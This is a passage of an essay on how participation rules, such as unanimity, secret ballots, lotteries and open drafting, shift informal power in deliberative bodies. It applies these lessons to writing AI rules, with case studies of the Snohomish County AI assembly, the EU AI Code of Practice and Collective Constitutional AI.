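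## Trials of rules meant to equalise influence

Random assignment stops a sponsor from giving each group a facilitator who shares its views. The sponsor must still choose how the groups decide, whether members vote in secret and whom to invite. Researchers have compared decision rules and voting methods in experiments, but evidence on random selection comes mostly from individual assemblies.

### Majority rule or unanimity

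Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, which seems likely to protect people whom a group tends to ignore. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, found that it helps whichever sex is in the minority, including men.

Between 2007 and 2009, the researchers recruited 470 students and other residents in two American communities and formed 94 groups of five. The date a person signed up for determined how many women their group would have, from none to five, and a roll of dice determined whether the group decided by majority or unanimous vote. Members knew that they would later earn money at a task, but not what the task was. They first had to agree on how to share the earnings. For example, they could let everyone keep what they earned, guarantee a minimum income, or split the total equally. They discussed this without a moderator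 and voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure who spoke and for how long.

An equal share of the talk in a group of five is 20%. The average shares were:

| Women in the group | Each woman, majority rule | Each man, majority rule | Each woman, unanimity | Each man, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
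| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, women got an equal share of the speaking time only when they made up four of the five members. Under unanimity, each woman spoke for 17% or 18% of the time, regardless of how many women were in the group. However, a lone man among four women spoke for 29% of the time under unanimity and only 18% under majority rule.

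Karpowitz and colleagues think a unanimity rule signals that a group must hear everyone, because one vote can block a decision. Members of the gender minority then speak more, by about the same amount whether they are men or women. But women start from a lower level, so the increase brings a lone woman roughly to an equal share and a lone man well above an equal share. Karpowitz and colleagues therefore advise groups to use unanimity when men outnumber women and majority rule when women are a large majority.

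Perceptions of influence followed a similar pattern. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were in the minority, a woman ranked first in 25% of groups under unanimity and 13% under majority rule. Where women were in the majority, a woman ranked first in 53% of groups under unanimity and 73% under majority rule. If sex made no difference, the figures would be roughly 28% where women were the minority, close to the result under unanimity, and 70% where they were the majority, close to the result under majority rule. The samples are small, though, and the gap between 25% and 13% is four groups versus two, out of 16.

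Interruptions may explain part of this. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, report that women who were outnumbered by men under majority rule received more negative than positive interruptions. These women then lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's. Positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones under unanimity rule or where there were many women.

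The experiment had only six to ten groups for each combination of rule and group make-up, and all the participants were white. The groups with three women under majority rule didn't fit the prediction, since men still talked much more than women. For anyone worried about capture, the main limit is that the researchers studied talk and perceived influence, not whose preferences won. As Siu found, talking more need not mean persuading more. A decision rule can evidently change who takes part in a discussion, but this experiment can't show whether it changes the decision.

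It also tested unanimity with a secret ballot, so the benefit may not carry over to a consensus meeting where objections are public, like that of the twelve volunteers. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that even with a secret ballot, unanimity may pressure a minority to give in at the end.

People can also be in a minority in several ways at once. The volunteers included one barrister and one school nurse. A unanimity rule might encourage anyone who is unusual in a group to speak up, though nobody tested this here. If it does, it would encourage the barrister, who had little need of encouragement, as well as the nurse. An organiser can match the rule to the number of women in a group, but that rule may suit another minority badly.

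These groups talked for 25 minutes on average, and the length of the discussion was unrelated to whether they had to decide unanimously. The veto may be a bigger problem in larger groups, because each additional member can block a proposal, as happened to Occupy the City's proposed executive committee.

Women spoke longest in groups without any men. An organiser could therefore let people who tend to have less influence in mixed discussions meet separately first and bring their own draft to the full group.

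### Secret ballots in villages

Village experiments come closer to measuring capture. If a village has to choose between a road and a well, researchers can ask residents beforehand which they want and then see whose preference is chosen.

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either at meetings of representatives or by direct vote. In the villages that voted, about 80% of people took part, roughly 20 times as many as attended the usual meetings, and villagers were much more satisfied. Voting had far less effect on which projects were chosen, although there was some evidence that projects chosen by women went to poorer areas when there was a vote.

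In a 2008 working paper, Olken concluded that direct participation can make a decision seem more legitimate "even when it has little effect on actual decisions". Participants' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that they had any influence. An AI company could hold a vote, publish high satisfaction scores and end up with almost the text it would have written anyway.

A larger experiment in Afghanistan, reported in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013), found that ballots did change decisions. It took place within a national programme that gave villages grants averaging about $31,000. Half of the 250 villages chose projects by secret ballot, and the vote counted only if at least half of the eligible adults took part. The other half held an open meeting, after which an elected village council decided at its own discretion. The meetings resembled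 the customary practice of elders deciding by consensus, which in very unequal villages can leave decisions to a few prominent men.

The researchers compared the chosen projects with what three groups had wanted beforehand: ordinary men, men from the local elite and women from the local elite. Ordinary men's preferences mattered under both procedures, while those of the two elite groups mattered only in villages that held meetings. Projects chosen at meetings were also closer to the village headman's house than those chosen by ballot, which is hard to explain unless headmen influenced the meetings. The comparison leaves out ordinary women, who could vote and whose wishes may have differed from those of all three groups.

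Beath and colleagues asked villagers how satisfied they were afterwards, to test whether elites had wanted different projects because they knew more about what would work. Satisfaction was lower where the chosen project was one the elite had preferred, which suggests that the elite's influence mainly served the elite. Although the ballots changed whose preferences counted, in the version published in 2017 they report no systematic evidence that ballots increased the average impact of projects such as wells and roads.

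Sample size may explain some of the difference between the two countries, since a study of 49 villages can easily miss an effect that shows up in 250. Indonesian elites may also have wanted mostly the same projects as their neighbours, in which case no voting method would have changed the outcome much.

Even in the Afghan villages that held a ballot, the council drew up the list of projects, as it did in every village. It consulted residents first, but they could not change the list later. About 40% of council members and 70% of council heads had belonged to the village's existing elite. When they wrote the list, they knew which procedure their village would use, and Beath and colleagues accept that some may have chosen the options strategically. If so, a ballot on a list written by the villagers themselves might have reduced the elite's influence further.

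Elite capture can also occur without greatly reducing a programme's benefits. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas and colleagues (2019) studied welfare programmes in Indonesia, partly through an experiment that varied how much influence local elites had over who received benefits. Relatives of formal leaders were more likely to benefit from some programmes, but the researchers estimated that ending elite capture completely would increase the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1%.

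That is a useful warning against assuming the worst, but it probably doesn't apply to written rules. When a village head's cousin wrongly receives a bag of rice, one household gains and the rest of the programme carries on, whereas a clause that lets a chatbot inform parents "where appropriate" applies to every teenager who uses it. The harm from capturing a text depends on how many people the text governs and how far it departs from what the participants wanted, and a very small group can make that departure large.

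### What a lottery leaves to the organisers

Ballots and decision rules do not help people who never attend. Random selection helps bring them in, especially when organisers also pay participants. It gives people with free time less of an advantage and makes it harder for a group of friends to take most of the places. But whoever sets the question, chooses the expert speakers and writes up the discussion can still influence the result.

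The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is probably the best-known test of how much these tasks matter. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot considered how France could meet the government's goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. A governance committee planned the sessions, and legal specialists helped turn the members' ideas into draft legislation. The convention produced 149 proposals.

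Giraudet and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, observed the convention and asked whether the organisers' extensive help had undermined the citizens' responsibility for the result. They judged that this input was significant but did not impair the citizens' agency, creativity or freedom of choice. The convention created agreement among its members but failed to win much support from the wider public.

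This is reassuring about the organisers' conduct, but it can't show how much the result depended on them. Observers can see whether members feel free to reject a suggestion, but not what the same 150 people would have proposed after hearing from other experts, and there was no second convention for comparison.

### An assembly on AI in Snohomish County

In May and June 2026, randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, spent three weekends writing recommendations on how their county government should use AI. Their work went through most of the same steps as drafting an AI constitution would.

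Two county council members, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, suggested the subject, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The council voted three to one for the process. Civic Genius, the non-profit programme that ran the assembly, had been looking for places to try the method. Residents had no say in the question. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, an early announcement by the organisation behind Civic Genius, says that members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient", which assumes that the county will use AI.

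Some members would have preferred to start with whether the county should use AI. On the first weekend they learned that it already had licence-plate cameras and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one person wondered aloud why they were there. Hillary Moralez came hoping to stop everything but later said she understood that this was "completely not an option". She also said the discussions had shown her how AI could help with services such as translation. Her change of mind could reflect the question members were given, what she learned, or both.

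The organisers posted 15,000 letters, delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, and used a lottery to draw a balanced group from the people who replied. Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is less than Washington's minimum wage. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 of the planned 40 members came on the first day and 29 helped to finish the recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a page for an event about the assembly, still says that 40 residents deliberated. If the missing people were mostly shift workers or parents of small children, the group that voted was less balanced than the one the organisers drew.

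The speakers included university professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway who was in town at the time. Another was the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a public-procurement company that partnered with Barrett and Greene on their favourable article. No county employee spoke. The county executive's office told KNKX that it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Several members complained that they couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. Keeping staff away reduced the county's influence, but it made members more dependent on outsiders, some of whom worked for AI companies.

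Eight facilitators guided the discussions, about one for every four members. They used sensible methods to help quieter people, such as having members write down an idea and discuss it with one other person before raising it with a larger group. They also decided which remarks were off the subject. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jessica Rhodes, who worried about the effect of data centres on the environment, said the facilitators had been "very dismissive" and kept steering people back to the point. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had a specific question to answer and that the facilitators needed to keep to it.

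Both may be right. The question was public, so holding people to it was formal power. But no stated rule could settle in advance whether a given comment about data centres fell within it, and the facilitators had discretion over that. Rhodes and a few others pushed back by writing a list of environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the facilitators agreed to attach it to the final report as an appendix. This worked because those members had time to spare. Even then, an appendix carries less weight than a recommendation the assembly has passed. KNKX counts the environment among the themes of the approved recommendations, so the main list didn't exclude it entirely.

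The members appear to have written the recommendations themselves. Youngblood had promised that they would "start with a blank page". They posted ideas on the walls, commented on each other's ideas with sticky notes, and edited the text on monitors at their tables. Different tables often made similar proposals, which she took as a sign that the ideas would appeal widely. She may be right, but every table had heard the same speakers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

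Finally, members voted anonymously on their phones. A proposal needed 80% to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. One proposal, for the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of jobs, failed with 79%. If all 29 members voted, it fell one vote short, and any six members could block a proposal that the other 23 wanted.

A high threshold prevents a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it favours people who are content with no rule. Those who wanted the county to remain free to replace whole departments didn't need to persuade anyone else. The organisers reduced this advantage by listing proposals that won between 50% and 80% of the vote as having "broad support" in the final report, so the council can see how close the vote was.

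The threshold may also have encouraged vague wording. The one unanimous recommendation is that the county should use AI only if, after weighing matters such as accuracy and accountability, "the tool is the best solution". An enthusiast and a sceptic can both vote for that, which leaves county staff to decide what the best solution is. Members also recommended an oversight board of technical experts, community members and county employees, and one member hoped it would classify systems by risk and plan the audits. Whoever appoints the board will then have a good deal of influence over what the assembly's rules mean in practice.

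A large screen showed the running count while people were still voting. Nobody could see how a neighbour had voted, but anyone who waited could see which side was winning and join it. The organisers could easily have prevented this by hiding the totals until the vote closed.

None of this is evidence of capture. Members could challenge the facilitators, and no one has shown that members would have chosen differently under other organisers. But nobody is well placed to rule capture out. The organisers named FIDE North America as the outside evaluator of the assembly, but it also advised on the design, so it is partly judging its own work.

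Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council received the 35 recommendations in July. Mead said he and his colleagues probably couldn't adopt all of them and any policy would be amended along the way, but he would be disappointed if the council filed them away. The council was to explain which proposals it would and wouldn't implement, and why. If it does, residents can compare the text they approved with the text that becomes law.

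### Where the power may move

The table lists the rules discussed here and the random assignment of discussion leaders. It leaves out any of Freeman's principles, such as rotation, that have been studied mainly by observing groups that already used them.

| Rule | Informal power it targets | Evidence | Where the power may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity where women are in the minority | Men's dominance of the discussion | Karpowitz and colleagues: a lone woman's share of talk was 18%, against 13% under majority rule. They did not test whose preferences won. | To anyone willing to hold out, including people who already have influence |
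| Majority rule where women are a large majority | A lone man's dominance of the discussion | Karpowitz and colleagues: his share was 18%, against 29% under unanimity | To the majority, which can ignore other minorities |
| Secret ballot | Local elites' influence over open meetings | Strong in Afghanistan, where Beath and colleagues found less elite influence on projects; weak in Indonesia, where Olken found little change in the projects chosen | To whoever writes the options |
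| Random selection with pay | The advantage of people with free time and connections | Case studies in France and Snohomish County, without comparison groups | To those who set the question, choose the speakers and run the discussion |
| An 80% threshold | A narrow majority's ability to speak for everyone | Snohomish County only, without a comparison | To small groups that prefer no rule, and to whoever interprets vague wording |
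| Keeping the sponsor's staff away | The sponsor's influence over what members hear | Snohomish County only; several members objected | To outside experts and companies |
| Members write the first draft | The advantage of whoever brings a finished text | Snohomish County only, without a comparison | To fluent writers and whoever merges similar proposals |
| Random assignment of discussion leaders | A sponsor's ability to place sympathetic leaders | Experiments show that leaders can sway groups, but they did not compare random assignment with other methods | To whoever chooses the pool of leaders and writes their instructions |

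## Who turns up when drafting is open to all

Most open drafting groups announce a meeting or share a document and then work with whoever appears, whereas a lottery can reach people who would never have volunteered. People with free time, money or professional knowledge are likely to have an advantage in open groups. Where attendance records include names, researchers can test this by looking those names up in other public files.

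### Speakers at planning meetings

Towns in Massachusetts hold public hearings on many proposals for new housing, and the minutes often give each speaker's name and address. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) collected minutes from 97 cities and towns around Boston for 2015 to 2017. They found 3,123 people who had commented on plans to build more than one home, and matched 83% of them to the state's list of registered voters.

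On average, the speakers were about eight years older than other voters, had been registered at the same address for 17 years rather than 12, and had voted in nearly twice as many elections. Women made up 51% of voters but 43% of speakers. The voter file doesn't record income, race or home ownership, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 people who spoke in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town but 22% of its speakers.

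The gap in opinion was far wider. Of all comments, 63% opposed the proposed housing and 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable housing despite local zoning rules. In Cambridge, where 80% voted to keep the law, 40% of comments were supportive. The comparison is imperfect, because a person can favour affordable housing in general and still object to a block of flats next door. But an official who judged public opinion by the hearings would have badly underestimated support for building.

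Einstein and colleagues attribute the gap to who bears the burdens of new housing. A new building brings traffic and noise to a few streets, while slightly cheaper housing benefits a whole region, including people who don't live in the town yet. Rules for AI can have similarly uneven effects. Suppose a group proposes that chatbots should refuse questions about drug doses. A pharmacists' association will probably notice and may send someone to the meeting. People who would have asked such a question next year won't come, because they don't yet know that the rule will affect them.

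Older people and men were more likely to speak, but among those who spoke, age did not predict opposition to housing, and sex barely predicted it. So an organiser who balanced the volunteers by age and sex would probably have heard much the same objections. When people choose whether to come, balancing them by visible traits doesn't guarantee a balance of opinion.

Some speakers also had resources that few of their neighbours could match. Many cited specific zoning laws or their own work as lawyers, engineers or architects. A man in Foxborough had commissioned his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. The formal rules also favoured property owners over tenants, because many towns sent hearing notices to the owners of neighbouring property. A landlord who lived elsewhere would receive one, while his tenants might never hear about the meeting.

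The speakers had no vote, but in the two cities the researchers examined closely, the boards listened to them. In Cambridge, board members repeated the neighbours' concerns about parking and sinking foundations, and asked for studies of both. Three months later, the developer returned with the studies and a plan for three homes instead of four, with twice as many parking spaces per home. In Worcester, a developer cut a project from 36 homes to 24, then withdrew it after the neighbours still objected. It's plausible that the speakers influenced these outcomes, but the boards might have made similar demands anyway. The same law on hearings applies to every town in the state, so the researchers couldn't compare towns with and without hearings.

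### A larger sample in California

Housing may be a special case, since homeowners have so much money at stake. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, studied city council meetings, which also cover issues such as budgets and policing. They transcribed more than 25,000 meetings in 115 Californian cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter files. Only about one registered voter in a thousand speaks at a meeting in a given year.

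| | Massachusetts speakers | Other voters | California speakers | Other voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| Homeowners | 78% (Arlington only) | 61% (all Arlington residents) | 74% | 70% |
| Registered Democrats | 32% | 32% | 54% | 48% |
| White, not Hispanic | No data | No data | 62% | 46% |

The gaps in age, sex and home ownership were smaller in California. That fits the explanation about costs, because a council meeting draws people with many different concerns. But the Massachusetts figure for home ownership comes from 85 people in one town, so the two states may differ less than the table suggests. The largest gap in California was in race, though it may be slightly overstated because the matching worked less well for names of African origin.

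Both studies show that people who turn up differ from those who don't, and the Massachusetts study shows that their opinions can differ too. Neither shows that the richest residents dominate, because neither measured speakers' incomes, and home ownership is only a rough guide to wealth.

Most of the Californian cities let people comment live from home during the pandemic, and 61 of them later ended this at different times, which allowed Martin and Venugopal to estimate the effect. Ending remote comment reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who they were, apart from some change in their ages. The journey to the town hall therefore explains little of the imbalance, and a video link is unlikely to bring a cross-section of the public into an online drafting group.

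### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The European Union tried open drafting on a much larger scale. Its AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply. The Code governs companies, unlike an AI constitution, but its drafters had to settle similar questions of value, such as which harms a developer must look for.

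In July 2024 the European Commission invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to apply to take part in the drafting, and its AI Office checked their eligibility. People who only used chatbots fit none of these categories, so the process was more open to organised interests and experts than to the public. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September.

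Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing serious risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them within companies. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the text. The European Commission's description of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks, but does not mention a vote among them.

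The drafts came quickly. The chairs published the first on 14 November, and the working groups began discussing it four days later. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs received 354 written submissions on it. They published the second draft on 19 December and asked for comments by 15 January, over Christmas. The chairs said in their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they had focused mainly on clarifying the text and adding essential details because time had been short. A third draft followed on 11 March 2025 and the final version on 10 July.

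A company with a large policy department can read a long technical draft over Christmas more easily than a charity with one person working on the subject. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but found it hard to take part because of its speed and the technical knowledge it required. Others accused the organisers of giving American technology companies privileged access.

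### Separate rooms for the companies

The accusation of privileged access came mainly from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, appeared in April 2025 and drew on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. Its main complaint was that the AI Office invited only model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations reportedly invited.

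Most of the other participants met the chairs in large online sessions, where they had to submit questions beforehand through a website. Others could upvote the questions, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. The Commission wrote in its account of the first round that participants could give spoken feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts may be accurate if only people with a speaking slot could talk. Corporate Europe Observatory also says the deadline to apply for a slot could pass before anyone had seen the document under discussion.

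The providers met the chairs on 23 October 2024, before the first draft existed. The European Commission explained that this draft drew on the providers' workshop and on a written consultation open to all sides. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible. The providers thus had an early advantage, much like the policy officer who circulated a draft about teenagers before the volunteers met.

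Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the complaint, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the process, in which providers attended the workshops as well as the general meetings. The Commission had given a better defence in its original call, where it said that providers would have separate workshops because they were the main addressees of the Code. They would have to carry out its measures, and they knew things about their models that the chairs needed to know.

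Industry made the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. A legal expert at a meeting run by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, noted that providers were only 5% of participants and argued that their expertise must take priority. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* puts industry as a whole at roughly 20%. But headcount is a poor measure of power in a process without a vote, because 50 people in a room with the drafters can easily have more influence than 950 typing questions into a website.

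Most of this advantage was formal power, because the rules granted it openly. Article 56 of the AI Act, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, allows the AI Office to invite all providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The workshops were not a secret arrangement, though one can object that the law was unfair or that companies had lobbied for it.

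Two other allegations, if true, do concern informal power. The Commission had promised, and promised again in December, to send all participants the minutes of the providers' workshops. Sources told the campaigners that the minutes never arrived. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version of the text. No published rule provided for that. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official and Oueslati worked on AI policy at a non-profit, so they were well placed to hear about it, but their article is an opinion piece and names no source for the claim. Regnier's denial came two months earlier, so it doesn't address this claim.

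The organisers also controlled what participants knew about one another. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that outsiders need to be able to organise so that they can pool money, knowledge and experience. Big companies usually already have trade associations for this. Publishing a list would have been easy, and the European Commission published one, along with the minutes, for a later code on labelling AI-generated content.

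Consultants had some discretion as well. The Commission hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. Insiders told the campaigners that this consortium reviewed or summarised written comments. The two campaign groups argue that both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone, for example, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The groups planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told them that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The ties also don't show that anyone slanted a summary. Showing that would require comparing the summaries with the original comments.

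### What changed between drafts

The campaigners' strongest evidence concerns the text. They compared the second and third drafts and found that several duties had become weaker, in ways that companies had asked for:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Companies carry out copyright checks | Companies make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
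| Copyright and the model's output | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the same revision as a more streamlined structure with refined commitments, and says that the copyright section kept its core measures in a simpler form. Simplification can't explain the first change in the table, because moving discrimination from a compulsory list to an optional one weakens the Code, even if it also makes the Code clearer.

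Google and Microsoft had both asked for that change in identical words, so they had probably coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. But the match is between their two lobbying papers, not between the papers and the Code, so it is good evidence of how the companies lobbied and much weaker evidence of why the chairs changed the draft.

The chairs could have had other reasons. The companies argued that the second draft went beyond the AI Act, and the chairs may have decided they were legally right. The political climate had also changed. In February 2025 the EU's technology commissioner promised that the Code would create no "extra burden", a week after criticism from Meta and Google. The American government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, but news of it came only in late April, so it more likely affected the final version than the third draft.

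A list of successful demands also doesn't show how many failed. If companies got 20 of their 200 requests, they did badly, but still much better than civil society groups that got two of 200. A fair test would collect every submission, record what each group asked for, and compare success rates for requests of similar importance. It would separate out demands that several groups made, since nobody can tell whose request succeeded. An unusual phrase that first appears in a private submission and later in the Code would be better evidence of influence than a general change in the same direction, and written reasons for each major edit would be better still.

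Even clear evidence that companies influenced the Code wouldn't show that they did so by attending workshops. The Code was voluntary, so a company could threaten not to sign, and Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't. One civil society representative told the campaigners that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Euronews (2025) reported that in June the Commission was still planning a workshop to persuade companies to sign. Companies would have had this leverage even without private workshops. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission had leverage too, because it could make the Code's measures the official way to comply even if companies refused to sign.

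Most of the leading companies eventually accepted the text. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta the prominent exception. The companies may have signed because they had got what they needed, or because signing was easier than proving compliance another way.

A company could reduce the number of companies the Code covered by refusing to sign, but civil society groups had no comparable threat because their leaving would not change its coverage. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared that the Code would become even weaker without them. An anonymous participant worried that staying would let the organisers claim their approval.

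### Volunteers who could use their own charter

The volunteer project BigScience ran from 2021 to 2022 and built BLOOM, a large language model that works in 46 human languages. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and a French public supercomputer supplied the computing power. Project members wrote an ethical charter that names values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. The people who agreed on these values belonged to the same project as those who collected the data and trained the model, so they depended far less on an outside sponsor than the participants in Brussels did.

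According to BigScience's own paper on BLOOM, more than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them contributed directly to something the project released. So even among volunteers, a smaller group did most of the recorded work. Participants came from 38 countries, with the largest number from the United States. They organised themselves into 30 working groups with chairs, and could join more than one. Some Hugging Face employees could work on BigScience as part of their jobs, while many other participants had to fit it around theirs. The policy officer in the meeting about teenagers had the same advantage as those employees.

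None of this shows who controlled the charter. The BLOOM paper calls it "collaboratively designed", which could describe fifty people editing a document or three people writing one and inviting comments. In a 2022 retrospective, participants discuss the diversity of those taking part as one challenge of research on this scale. But the number of people who registered can't show whose wording survived. The charter's successive versions, showing who made each edit, would be much better evidence.

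### Knowledge that doesn't turn up by itself

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, argues in *When Decentralization Fails* that open participation has a predictable bias, because the people who come to participatory design sessions are usually "activists, academics, and professionals in the participation industry". It criticises groups that want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to affected communities, and argues that nobody has explained how to stop an organised or articulate minority from taking over.

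The essay gives no attendance figures for this. The Massachusetts speakers don't fit the description well, since most spoke only once, about a building in their own town. The European process fits better, because its entry rules favoured organisations and experts. But the essay's list leaves out companies, which had the most staff and the closest access to the drafters in Brussels.

Supporters of participation reply that affected people know things nobody else does. The essay gives the example of a content moderator in Kenya who reviews posts for Meta's contractor and understands the psychological toll of the work in a way an American ethics researcher can't. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) has hired data workers in four countries, including Venezuela and Syria, to investigate and describe their own jobs. Cohen and Suzor add that citizens who deliberate on behalf of everyone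 often lack the mandate and the competence to make assumptions about people who are absent.

Both arguments can be right, because unrepresentative participants can supply knowledge but have a weaker claim to decide for everyone else. A moderator's account of her work is valuable even if she is the only moderator in the room and not at all typical. But if the group then votes on how much disturbing material a company may ask people to review, it matters a great deal how many moderators are present and whether they want the same thing as other moderators.

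The Cosmos Institute would rather rely on existing bodies whose members use AI in their work, such as associations of oncologists for AI in cancer care. Oncologists know things that a general assembly wouldn't. But a reader objects in a comment beneath the essay that members of a profession may call a technology unsafe when they mainly fear for their jobs. Patients also have relevant knowledge, but they don't belong to the oncologists' association.

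DAIR sought out data workers instead of waiting for them to answer an open invitation. A group that needs a content moderator's knowledge will probably also have to find one, pay her and hold the meeting outside her shift. Cohen and Suzor likewise say that companies will need to cover the full cost of taking part for people who aren't already involved. Recruiting people this way gives the organiser more power over who attends, so the group should be able to see whom the organiser approached and propose others.

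## A step-by-step audit of Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used a survey company to recruit about 1,000 Americans, instead of issuing an open call, and asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it. The process is probably the best-documented case of public input on AI values, because the organisers published their data, their code and a list of their own judgement calls.

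The experiment is over, and employees wrote most of Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which is 80 pages long according to Nossel's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. But any developer that asks the public for rules will have to take most of the same steps.

Participants voted alone on short statements and never met, so fluent speakers and groups of friends had little chance to dominate. Taking part required only a few minutes of free time. The organisers were therefore the most likely to hold informal power. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of CIP led the project jointly with Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic.

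| Step | Who decided | What they could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the public | The four leaders | Recruited through adverts, newspaper articles or groups such as Black in AI |
| Choosing the software | The project team | Used All Our Ideas, which asks people to choose between two statements |
| Writing seed statements | Huang and Siddarth, with input from Lovitt | Picked other examples |
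| Moderating submissions | CIP alone | Brought in an outside moderator |
| Setting the cut-off | The four leaders | Kept every statement and given popular ones more weight in training |
| Merging similar statements | The four leaders | Left the duplicates in |
| Rewording | The four leaders | Put each public sentence unchanged into a fixed template |
| Training the model | Ganguli and Thomas Liao of Anthropic | Written new training questions to suit the public's principles |

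### Recruiting and prompting the public

The survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. Its tools didn't allow the organisers to balance the sample by race.

To take part, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues describe this as removing people with no familiarity with the subject. They expected little bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But a person can hear of ChatGPT without discussing or reading about it, so the screen was stricter than that figure suggests. The organisers had a good reason for it, since pilots without it attracted confused and off-topic submissions. It still excluded people who took no interest in AI but would soon encounter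 a chatbot at their bank or doctor's surgery.

Participants used Polis, open-source software for voting on statements. CIP had worked with it before, and Anthropic had collaborated with its developers. The team nearly chose All Our Ideas instead and abandoned a working prototype shortly before the launch. The choice mattered because All Our Ideas can show which of two popular ideas people care about more, while Polis records only whether they agree with each one.

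The first person to log in could vote only on the organisers' 21 seed statements, and had to vote on all of them before adding one of her own. Later participants had to vote on at least 30 statements first. This requirement reduced repetition and nonsense, but it also meant everyone read other people's ideas before writing anything.

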